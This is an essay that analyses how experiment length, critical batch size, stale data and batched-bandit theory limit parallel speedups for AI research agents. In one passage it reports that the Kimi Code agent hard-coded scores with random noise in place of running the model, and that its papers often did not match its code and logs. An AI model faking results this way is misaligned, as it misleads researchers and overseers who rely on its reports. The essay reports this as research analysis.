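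In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial agents carry out whole research projects, from the first idea to a finished paper. The agents' average times ranged from 4 to 13 hours per project. The final training runs of large models can take much longer. Many of the largest took about three months, according to data collected by Epoch AI.

The table turns these durations into rounds per year, assuming that each experiment starts as soon as the previous one ends.

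| Experiment | Duration | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run in autoresearch | 5 minutes | 105,120 |
| Training run in Chen and colleagues | 30 minutes | 17,520 |
| Median run in Safdar and Saadeldin | 2.5 hours | 3,504 |
| Whole project in Zhang and colleagues | 4.1 to 13 hours | 674 to 2,137 |
| Hugging Face's one-billion-parameter ablation | 1.5 days | 243 |
| Longest run in Safdar and Saadeldin | 6 days | 61 |
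| Final training of SmolLM3 | 30 days | 12 |
| Final training of xAI's Grok 3 | 90 days | 4 |
| Final training of LG's EXAONE 4.0 | 133 days | 2.7 |

Most of these figures are upper limits, because they leave out planning, queueing and evaluation. In Chen and colleagues' study, a team of five agents typically tested about 150 methods in up to 48 hours. If a team used all 48 hours, each agent took about 1.6 hours per method, and the half-hour of training was less than a third of that. At that pace, an agent would test about 5,500 methods a year. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent finished about 130 runs of more than five minutes in ten weeks. That is about 680 a year, a fifth of the number its median run time would allow.

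### Where research agents' time goes

Zhang and colleagues gave the agents 13 computer science topics and three attempts at each, which produced 117 papers. The experiment stage took 67 to 83 per cent of the clock time, depending on the agent. That stage includes both waiting for experiments to run and writing and fixing the code, which a faster-thinking agent could speed up. Zhang and colleagues don't report the two separately. If the whole stage was waiting, an agent that did everything else instantly would finish only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. If half of the stage was coding, it would finish 2.4 to 3 times as fast.

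A quick project also isn't necessarily an efficient way to gain experience. Kimi Code was the fastest of the three agents, at 4.1 hours per paper, but in 77 per cent of its papers the results or methods didn't match the code and logs. In one case it had written the scores into the program and added random variation without running the model, so it could learn nothing about the model from the results.

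Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better hardware would help by rerunning the eight topics that needed graphics chips. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent eight H100s in place of a single, older A6000 (though their description of the set-up mentions only one H100). The average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that experimental design, not computing power, held Codex back. This is consistent with Codex planning fewer than six experiments per project and often describing them as pilot studies.

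But this is weak evidence about waiting. The scores measured the quality of the papers, not how soon the results arrived. They came from three AI reviewers who disagreed widely about what deserved a good mark, and the rerun covered only 24 papers by one agent, so the quarter-point drop could easily be noise. Zhang and colleagues also kept to the budget of the original runs, so they didn't test what Codex could do with more time on the faster chips. An agent that planned more ambitious experiments might have benefited from those chips.

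Safdar and Saadeldin come closer to measuring the wait. Training and queueing for chips took about 90 per cent of their ten-week project, and the agent's own activity took the other 10 per cent. If the agent had thought and written code instantly, the project would still have taken about nine weeks.

They don't say how much of the wait was queueing, but their other figures give a rough limit. Ten weeks is 1,680 hours. The jobs used about 2,400 chip-hours and none used more than two chips, so training must have taken at least 1,200 hours if the jobs never overlapped. That leaves at most about 300 hours of queueing. It also means the average run lasted over nine hours, although the median was two and a half. A typical job often spent longer in the queue than in training, but a small number of long runs took most of the time overall.

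The 90 per cent figure depends partly on Safdar and Saadeldin's rule that the agent run only one experiment at a time, so that it could tell which change had caused each result. Many of its early tests concerned ordinary training settings, and it could have run some of these in parallel. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the work had to be done in sequence. It also covers only one project, on a shared university cluster. A large AI company could give an agent more chips and a shorter queue, but it would probably also want answers about much larger models.

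More rounds wouldn't always have helped this agent either. Its first change to the network produced about 80 per cent of the total improvement on the first set of images. In a later stretch of 29 proposals, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Its success rate recovered after the researchers gave it access to scientific papers, let it change the code more freely and told it to look for new mechanisms. They made these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. But for several weeks' worth of experiments, the agent seems to have lacked good ideas more than results.

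### What short runs can miss

The agent in that study also learned some lessons that stopped being true when it changed the dataset and network. It began by training a network of about 6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points when it stopped using mixup, a common technique that blends training images together. It then moved to a network of 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and there mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The effects of two other settings also reversed. The agent didn't notice that its old findings might no longer hold, and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

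Network size may not fully explain this, because the images and parts of the training procedure also changed. Still, a researcher who relied on the experiments that used less compute would have made the wrong choice three times.

The same problem arises when a method helps large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations (additions and multiplications) but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

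Hugging Face's ablation used about 2.7 × 10^20 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That would put it near the small end of Davidson's example, where the gain might be hard to tell from noise. The eight-chip machine it ran on would need about 150 years to perform 10^25 operations.

Davidson doubts that this would slow an intelligence explosion much, partly because he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right. Until they do, it's best to read the top rows of the table as counting only rounds on questions that such short runs can settle.

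### The length of frontier runs

Researchers get most of their results from runs much smaller than a final training run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments rather than for final training or serving users, according to media reports that Epoch AI analysed. But if a question can be answered only at full size, the length of a frontier training run determines how often researchers can test it.

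Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The estimate is based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. Among the best-known of these, most of the growth came early. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 15 days and GPT-4, released in 2023, for 95. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 89 days in 2024, and Grok 3 took 90 in 2025. The newest model in Epoch AI's list dates from July 2025, so the estimate doesn't cover the leading models of 2026.

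Training can't usefully keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early has to commit to older methods and chips. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at 3 times a year and progress in what a dollar of hardware can do at 1.35 times. Together that makes a dollar of training about 4.05 times as effective each year. For a run that lasts T years and has to end on a fixed date, a simple version of the trade-off is

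**value of the run = T × 4.05^(−T)**

The first part grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse technology. The value is highest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. If training times had kept growing at the same rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, and a developer would then have time for fewer than two full-length rounds a year.

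The limit would fall if AI systems sped up research. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be 5.7 months, and if they improved 30-fold, it would be about 3.2 months. Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to train for less time, which lets them fit in more rounds. But the effect is modest, because halving the best length requires squaring the yearly rate of improvement, from about fourfold to about 16-fold.

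A developer can also shorten a run by adding chips, up to a limit that depends on how much data the training can use at each step. Researchers can learn from a run before it ends by watching the loss as it falls and testing saved copies of the model.

### Operations and days

People often measure the scale of a training run by its number of operations, but that number doesn't directly measure how long the run takes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had usually guessed too high.

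A LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. Another user replied that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more.

To turn operations into time, one also needs to know how many chips the developer used and how fast they ran:

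**training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)**

If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, performing 10^26 operations takes 29 days with 100,000 chips and 145 days with 20,000. Training times for real models vary just as much, even when the number of operations is similar. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations and 15 days to train, while BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 3.7 × 10^23 operations and 117 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days.

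Kaplan's disclosure therefore doesn't indicate how many rounds Anthropic gets in a year. It does affect estimates of how many near-frontier experiments the company can run, since Davidson defines their size as a share of a frontier run. If that run is half as large as outsiders thought, the same research chips can carry out twice as many such experiments. So the disclosure supports the view that copies of an AI researcher could find plenty of frontier results to share, but it doesn't affect the argument about waiting.

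### Failures that take days to appear

The wait may be longer for some kinds of research than for others. Chen and colleagues studied alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because a short test could score each one. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They don't expect alignment research to stop, but they worry that it will progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

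Experiments take a long time when failures are rare and each task is slow. Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of every hundred tasks, and each task takes three days. Researchers would need about 300 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. To check whether a new training method had halved the rate, they would need roughly 4,700 tasks with the old model and as many with the new one, by the usual statistical standards.

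Parallel copies can deal with the rarity. With enough chips, a developer could run all 9,400 tasks at the same time and have the answer in three days, but no sooner. If the method didn't work, the next attempt would take another three days. A fix that needed 20 attempts, each building on the last, would take 60 days, compared with ten hours if each test took half an hour.

Some capabilities are also slow to measure, as in Noam Brown's example of models that think for weeks. But capability researchers can take a shortcut by using the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training on text. Kaplan calls this loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers teach a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so researchers can't use it to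 detect failures that arise from that later training.

So alignment research will be slower only if its own short tests are poor guides to what happens over days. Chen and colleagues offer some encouragement, since the methods their agents picked using short benchmarks also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations they tried. In a separate experiment, they used such conversations to score changes to the training of a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent tested over 50 changes in about 60 hours, or roughly one every 70 minutes.

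But the conversations in the main study had at most five turns, and the researchers did not check whether the same methods would hold up over several days of independent work. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for quick measurements that predict slow failures, and for ways to stop unpromising experiments early or forecast their results. Until researchers have such measurements, agents that choose methods by half-hour tests will mostly gain experience of failures that appear in that time.

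## Critical batch size and the limits of parallel data collection

Developers already pool experience from parallel workers whenever they train a large model. Thousands of chips process different examples at the same time, and their results are combined to update one shared set of parameters. Engineers can measure how much time the extra parallel work saves by repeating a run with more or fewer examples per update. Liang, by contrast, had to assume what share of scientific work must be done in sequence.

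### What a gradient step does

A model's gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. In each training step, the program computes the gradient and moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate.

The true gradient is an average over all the data. Computing it would take far too long, so the program estimates it from a batch of examples. Different examples, such as a recipe and a court judgment, push the parameters in partly different directions, and averaging over many examples cancels out most of this noise. If the program draws examples independently, using four times as many halves the typical error, and using a hundred times as many cuts it to a tenth.

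The benefit of a larger batch runs out because even a perfect gradient gives only the slope at the model's current position. Once the estimate is nearly right, doubling the batch doubles the computation but gives almost the same direction. The program has to take the step before it can compute the slope at the new position.

### The noise scale and the trade-off

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where this happens. Let G be the true gradient and B the number of examples in a batch. The matrix Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and the matrix H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. After a step of size ε from a point where the loss is L,

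**expected loss = L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)**

The second term is the gain from moving downhill. The third is the cost of overshooting, which is larger when the gradient is noisy. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

**improvement per step = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale/B)**

where the noise scale is tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels out and leaves

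**gradient noise scale = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²**

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, and |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient, so the noise scale is the ratio of noise to signal. If the variances add up to 1,000 and the squared length is 1, the noise scale is 1,000. A batch of 100 examples then achieves 9 per cent of the maximum improvement per step, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50 per cent, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91 per cent.

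If the noise scale stayed the same throughout training, the number of steps needed, S, would be S_min × (1 + noise scale/B), where S_min is the number needed with perfect gradients. The number of examples, E, is B times S, which works out as E_min × (1 + B/noise scale). Multiplying the two excesses together gives

**(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1**

The noise scale changes during real training, but McCandlish and colleagues found that this curve still fitted most of their runs well. They defined the critical batch size as E_min ÷ S_min.

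| Batch size ÷ critical size | Steps ÷ minimum | Examples ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Making the batch ten times larger cuts the number of steps by 45 per cent but requires 5.5 times as many examples. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 8 per cent.

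The steps correspond to rounds of experiments, and the examples correspond to results. The number of steps can be rewritten as S_min + E_min/B, which is Amdahl's law with one worker per example. S_min is the serial part, and E_min is the work that the workers can share.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for the team video game Dota 2. They expected harder tasks to have larger critical sizes because their examples have less in common. The critical size also typically grew tenfold or more during training, since the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays roughly constant.

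### How the critical size changes

The noise scale has proved a poor guide for today's language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They resumed training OLMo language models from copies saved at different stages, trying several batch sizes from each copy. After two billion more tokens, they looked for the largest batch size that had not noticeably worsened the loss. This test is stricter than the 2018 definition, which allows the amount of data to double.

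Even so, the measured critical sizes were several orders of magnitude above the noise scale. The 2018 derivation assumes a simpler training algorithm than language-model developers use, and the short formula also assumes equal curvature in every direction. But the measurements did confirm that the critical size rises during training. It was near zero at the start, grew quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in models with one billion and seven billion parameters.

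Merrill and colleagues used this to train a one-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice during training. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original in 43 per cent fewer steps. With enough chips to keep the time per step constant, training would be about 1.75 times as fast.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 100 times as much data, a developer can therefore use batches about ten times as large. But the minimum number of steps is the amount of data divided by the critical batch size, so it also grows about tenfold. To keep the run equally short, developers have to make each step faster as well as add chips to process more data in parallel.

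In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), 512 chips took 5.1 seconds to train a very large model on a batch of four million tokens. At that pace, training on ten trillion tokens would take 2.5 million steps, or 148 days. With four times as many chips and a batch of 16 million tokens, training would take 37 days if each step still took 5.1 seconds. Beyond the critical batch size, adding more chips would save progressively less time.

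The 2018 formula is also wrong about very small batches. As Schaipp (2026) notes in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, it implies that a batch of one makes the best use of data, whereas in practice the best batch grows with the amount of data. Schaipp instead models the loss with separate terms for the number of parameters N, the tokens per batch M, and the number of steps K:

**loss = constant + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ**

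Larger batches reduce the third term but leave the last one unchanged. If a deadline allows too few steps, no amount of parallel data can make up for the missing ones.

A better training algorithm can raise the limit, so it would count as parallelization technology in Trammell's terms. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a newer algorithm, Muon, keeps working well at batch sizes where AdamW, the usual choice, starts to waste data. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five algorithms and found that the best one for batches of up to a million tokens was third best at two million. They then increased the batch size 16-fold partway through training, which made the loss worse. By keeping the small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curves most sharply, they removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the damage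 over the next stretch of training. The limit may therefore come mostly from a tiny fraction of the directions in which the model can be updated.

But the limit gets tighter when developers run short of new text and have to train on the same data repeatedly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a batch of about 262,000 tokens, because the noise in small batches helped stop it from memorising its data. Given enough time, a run on 16 chips with small batches beat one on 64 chips with large batches.

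Min also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of text. Getting close to the lowest possible loss would take 340 million steps, or 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. Splitting the model across eight times as many chips would cut that to about six years. Min calls this an extreme extrapolation, and a developer would stop far sooner and accept a slightly worse model. Many companies could afford the chips, but none could get the result within a year by adding more.

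### Experience that the model has to gather

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own data by attempting tasks. A research agent's position is closer to this than to training on ordinary text, which exists before training starts. *IMPALA* (2018) describes an early large-scale system for this kind of learning. Many "actors", each with a copy of the model, play a game and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the model and sends the new version back.

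In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the limit in a 30-billion-parameter language model learning to solve maths problems. They varied the number of attempts per update, adjusted the learning rate to match, and kept the hardware the same. The table shows what the model needed to reach about 77 per cent on competition problems. The counts are approximate because the model was tested only at intervals.

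| Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 attempts cut the number of updates eightfold without increasing the total number of attempts. Above that size, the model needed 60 per cent more attempts in total, and training took longer than with the smallest batch in the table. But the number of updates kept falling, from 15 to 6, so a developer with enough spare chips to run all the attempts in a batch at once might still save time by using the largest batch.

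The learning rate also affects the limit. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, studied the common practice of making several updates from each set of attempts. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 attempts to 2,000. They also found that training could collapse, with the model suddenly losing most of its ability. Without the usual limit on how far each update can shift the model's behaviour, a run with 512 attempts per set collapsed after 648 updates, and runs with 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80. All of these runs collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 attempts, so making fewer, larger updates didn't let the model learn safely from more experience.

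### Stale data

If the learner waits for every attempt to finish before it updates the model, most of the chips sit idle during the slowest attempts. Developers avoid this with asynchronous training, in which the actors keep generating attempts while the learner updates the model. But then some of the data comes from an older version of the model. The staleness of an attempt is the number of updates the learner has made since the version that produced it.

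OpenAI faced this problem when it trained its Dota 2 players. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the actors sent in data after every 30 seconds of play and fetched new parameters about once a minute, to keep staleness between 0 and 1. The team also tried to use each piece of experience about once, because reusing it slowed learning considerably.

Language models can take much longer to finish one attempt, which makes the problem harder to avoid. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how often the actors received the latest model. The largest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between deliveries. If the actors got a new model every 16 updates instead of every four, that learning rate fell to about a quarter. Lowering the learning rate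 could also just delay a collapse, so a run that had improved for a long time could still be unstable.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) likewise found that allowing more staleness slowed early learning, even though it let the system process more data. The delay includes both the time an attempt takes and the time the finished attempt waits for the learner.

Other results suggest that developers can manage the problem of stale data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared training in alternating phases with a streaming system, in which actors switch to each new model immediately, even halfway through an answer. The streaming system learned faster and performed better at the end of training. It did equally well with a maximum staleness of 4 or 8. In *GAC*, a 2026 paper on correcting for stale data, ordinary training collapsed at a staleness of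 32. With the correction, an eight-billion-parameter model trained at a staleness of 16 scored 53.7 per cent on reasoning tests, against 53.8 per cent with fresh data.

Some of the apparent harm from staleness may instead come from problem difficulty. In *DORA* (2026), attempts that were one update old had a pass rate of 55.6 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for fresh ones. But harder problems take longer to answer, so the learner is more likely to update the model before those attempts finish. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap disappeared. This comparison measures how good the stale answers were but doesn't directly measure how much the model learned from them.

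### From training examples to experiments

Research agents face the same trade-off between rounds and results. Suppose a project needs at least 20 rounds and at least 1,000 experiments, and follows the 2018 curve. Its critical width is then 50 experiments at a time. If each experiment takes a day and a half, the project would go as follows:

| Experiments at a time | Rounds | Total experiments | Days |
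|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 60 |
| 500 | 22 | 11,000 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 20.2 | 101,000 | 30.3 |

The critical width might also rise as a field matures, just as the critical batch size rises during training. When most of the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise in the scores, researchers need many runs to tell which changes help, and parallel copies can do these runs at the same time. An early project with large, obvious gains would benefit less from parallel copies.

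Staleness is a problem for research too. If a team improves its baseline every day and an experiment takes a week, the result applies to a baseline that is seven versions old. The longest experiments, which may matter most at the frontier, would give the stalest results. In reinforcement learning, the program can partly correct for staleness by calculating how likely the current model is to give the same answer. Researchers have no such calculation for an old ablation, so they may have to run it again, as the agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's study did after mixup went from harmful to helpful.

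The analogy is weakest in explaining why extra results stop helping. The examples in a batch are all drawn from the same pool and used to estimate one gradient, whereas experiments can answer different questions. If a thousand copies test a thousand different changes, the last result may be as useful as the first, so the critical width could be much larger than any figure taken from training would suggest.

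But copies of the same model may also choose very similar experiments, which makes them worse than random draws. If every pair of n estimates has a correlation of r, then averaging them is only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

**equivalent independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)**

If a thousand estimates have a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, they give about as much information as ten independent estimates. This is one way to quantify Trammell's worry about copies that share the same biases.

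Developers already choose which experience to gather in reinforcement learning. Li, Wang and colleagues removed problems that the model always or never solved, and favoured those it solved about half the time. Their method learns by comparing eight attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing if all eight succeed or all fail. The chance of seeing both outcomes is 99 per cent when the model's success rate is 50 per cent, but only 8 per cent when its success rate is 99 per cent. Choosing better problems therefore raised the share of attempts that were informative. Research agents could do the same by choosing experiments whose results they can't already guess.

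Pooling is also much easier in training than in research. The training program averages the gradients from every chip and uses the result to update the shared model, usually within seconds. Experimental results can't be combined this way, because testing separate improvements together takes another round of experiments.

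## What is lost when experiments run at once instead of in sequence

Sourbut discounts parallel experiments because they cannot build on each other's results. The right discount depends on the problem and can range from almost nothing to the entire benefit of having more copies.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a laboratory can run k experiments at a time, and each takes a day.

Parallel work helps most when researchers are looking for a rare success and a failure gives no hint about where to look next. If each design works with probability p, the average number of rounds until one works is

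**rounds = 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^k)**

If one design in 1,000 works, finding it takes 1,000 days on average at one test a day, and 10.5 days at 100 tests a day. The speedup stays close to the number of tests per batch as long as most batches contain no success. If half of all designs worked, running ten tests at once would only cut the average search from two days to about one, and it would use ten experiments instead of an average of two. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) models this trade-off. Each batch has a fixed cost plus a cost for each option in it, so large batches reduce waiting but include tests that an earlier result would have made unnecessary.

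The gain from running experiments at once is much smaller when researchers are trying to locate a threshold. For example, training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high, so a team might search about a million (2^20) candidate values for the highest safe one. Testing the middle value rules out half the candidates, so one test at a time takes 20 rounds. With 1,023 tests at a time, the team can divide the range into 1,024 equal parts, leaving 1,024 candidates after the first round and one after the second. In general, k tests at a time speed up the search by a factor of log2(k + 1), which here is 10. That tenfold speedup takes 2,046 experiments instead of 20, and finishing in a single round would take more than a million.

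Adding copies does not help when each run needs the previous run's output. A developer might train a model, use it to write training data for a second model, and use the second to write data for a third. The developer cannot start training the third model until the second exists, no matter how many machines are free.

| Problem | Rounds, one at a time | Rounds, 1,023 at a time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
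| Rare success, one in a million | 1,000,000 on average | 978 on average | about 1,022 |
| Threshold among 2^20 positions | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Chain of 20 runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |

### Sharing results between bandit players

A lot of research falls between these cases. A team may want to know which of a hundred training recipes scores best on average, when each recipe's score varies from run to run. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", of unknown average value, and sees a noisy reward after each choice. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) traces the model to a 1933 paper on designing better medical trials.

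*Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) analyzes how much faster k players can find a good arm than one player can. Each player tries one arm per time step and sees the reward immediately, but learns the other players' results only when they all communicate. If they never communicate, they are no faster than one player, because each must solve the whole problem alone. A simple vote at the end doesn't help either, since each player would still need enough tries to have a reasonable chance of being right.

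But the players can do much better with one exchange of messages if they divide up the arms first. Suppose 10,000 players face 1,000 arms. Each player picks 60 arms at random, spends half of its tries looking for the best of them, and uses the other half to measure that arm more precisely. On average, at least 200 players will choose the best of all 1,000 arms. The players then exchange results, discard every arm that 100 or fewer players chose, and take the remaining arm with the highest average reward. With k players, this method finds the best arm about √k times as fast as a single player, or 100 times as fast here, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hillel and colleagues also proved that for some sets of arms, no method with a single exchange at the end can do better than √k, apart from those factors.

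They left open whether a second exchange would help. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that it does when the players have a fixed amount of time. With C exchanges, the speed-up is about k^(C/(C+1)), again leaving out logarithmic factors. For 1,000 players, this gives:

| Exchanges | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 178 |
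| 5 | 316 |
| 10 | 534 |

With k players, getting close to the full k-fold speedup takes at most about ln k rounds, and Tao and colleagues proved that it can't take many fewer. Since ln k is about 7 for a thousand players and 14 for a million, that increase in players only doubles the number of rounds.

The players in this model see their own results immediately, so the losses in the table come from pooling too rarely. Research agents also have to wait for their own experiments. Another of Hillel and colleagues' methods works even with that wait, because the players don't change their plans between exchanges. In each round, they try every remaining arm equally often. After round r, they discard any arm whose average is more than 2^(−r) below the highest average. They need at most eight rounds to get within 0.01 of the best arm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the speed-up is the full factor of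 k.

The method needs a very large number of experiments. With 100 arms and 95 per cent confidence, any arm that survived to the eighth round would have been tried about 1.7 million times. This is partly because the guarantee covers rewards as noisy as coin flips. Repeated training runs usually vary much less, so a real team would need far fewer experiments. Still, the method saves rounds only for a team with enough chips to run each round's experiments at once.

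### How few batches are enough

Medical researchers also have to wait for results, and may not know for months whether a treatment worked. They usually treat patients in batches, and want as few patients as possible to get the worse treatment. Statisticians measure the loss from worse treatments as regret, the total reward lost by not always using the best option. If one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 50 per cent, each patient who gets the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret.

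Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied two treatments and a fixed number of batches, M. Their policy splits each batch equally between the treatments until a statistical test finds that one is better, and then uses only that one. If the test is still undecided when the last batch starts, every patient in it gets the treatment with the better average so far. For T patients, the worst-case regret is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

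**T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))**

Perchet and colleagues proved that no policy with M batches can do substantially better. Without batches, the worst-case regret is about √T. For a million patients, the formula gives:

| Batches | Worst-case regret | Compared with no batches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 3 | 2,683 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 1,585 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1.25 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

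Most of the benefit of seeing results along the way comes from the first few batches, because the number of batches needed to come close to √T grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of T. In one example, researchers check each patient's health six months after treatment. A trial with the recommended batches would take a year and a half, while a standard bandit algorithm could use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years.

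In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the result to any number of options. They also considered a stricter standard, under which the policy must also do nearly as well as possible on easy problems, where the best option stands out. About log T batches are enough to meet that standard, or 14 for a million trials, and not many fewer would do. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) likewise found that increasing the number of batches from a small multiple of log T to T improves regret by no more than a constant factor.

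Batch sizes matter a great deal. With three batches and a million patients, the first decision under Perchet and colleagues' formulas comes after roughly 4,000 patients and the second after roughly 95,000. If the three batches were equal, about 167,000 patients would get the worse treatment before anybody looked at the results. Choosing the batch sizes during the trial helps very little, according to Gao and colleagues.

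These schedules assume that a batch of 900,000 experiments takes no longer than a batch of 4,000. A laboratory with 1,000 machines can't run batches that large at once, but it could run a million one-day experiments in a thousand rounds. That is far more than the 14 rounds it needs, so it would be limited by its chips rather than by the number of rounds. Rounds become the limit when the laboratory can run only a few experiments per machine.

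The proofs also assume that the options and their average values stay the same, that the researcher knows the total number of trials in advance, and that repeated trials of an option are independent. The last two assumptions are often reasonable for training runs. But a laboratory's options change as its models do. The effect of mixup, for example, changed when Safdar and Saadeldin's agent moved to a larger network and different images.

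### Choosing a batch while results are pending

In the basic bandit problem, testing one option reveals nothing about the others. In practice, a learning rate of 0.0011 will probably work about as well as one of 0.001. Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding good settings with few expensive tests, takes advantage of this. It usually relies on a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives each setting a predicted score and an uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near settings that the researcher has already tested. A common rule is to test the setting with the highest value of

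**predicted score + c × uncertainty**

where a larger c favours exploring unfamiliar settings.

If ten machines are free, this rule would give them all the same setting, because the scores don't change until a result comes in. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) presents a method that avoids this by reducing the uncertainty around a test as soon as it starts, as if the result had come back exactly as predicted. This is possible because the uncertainty in a Gaussian process depends on which settings are tested, not on the results.

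Suppose c is 2, and a learning rate of 0.001 has a predicted score of 80 and an uncertainty of 4, for a total of 88 (80 plus 2 times 4). A rate of 0.0011 has a total of 87 (79 plus 8), and a rate of 0.01 has a total of 86 (74 plus 12). The first machine tests 0.001. While that test runs, the uncertainty at 0.001 and 0.0011 falls to about 1, so their totals drop to 82 and 81, and the second machine tests 0.01.

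These imaginary results can make the program overconfident, because the upper limits it calculates drift during a batch and may stop being valid (*Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification*, 2020). Desautels and colleagues correct for this by widening the uncertainty at the start. They proved that running tests in batches then raises the total regret by only a constant factor for many common models, provided the batch size grows very slowly compared with the number of tests.

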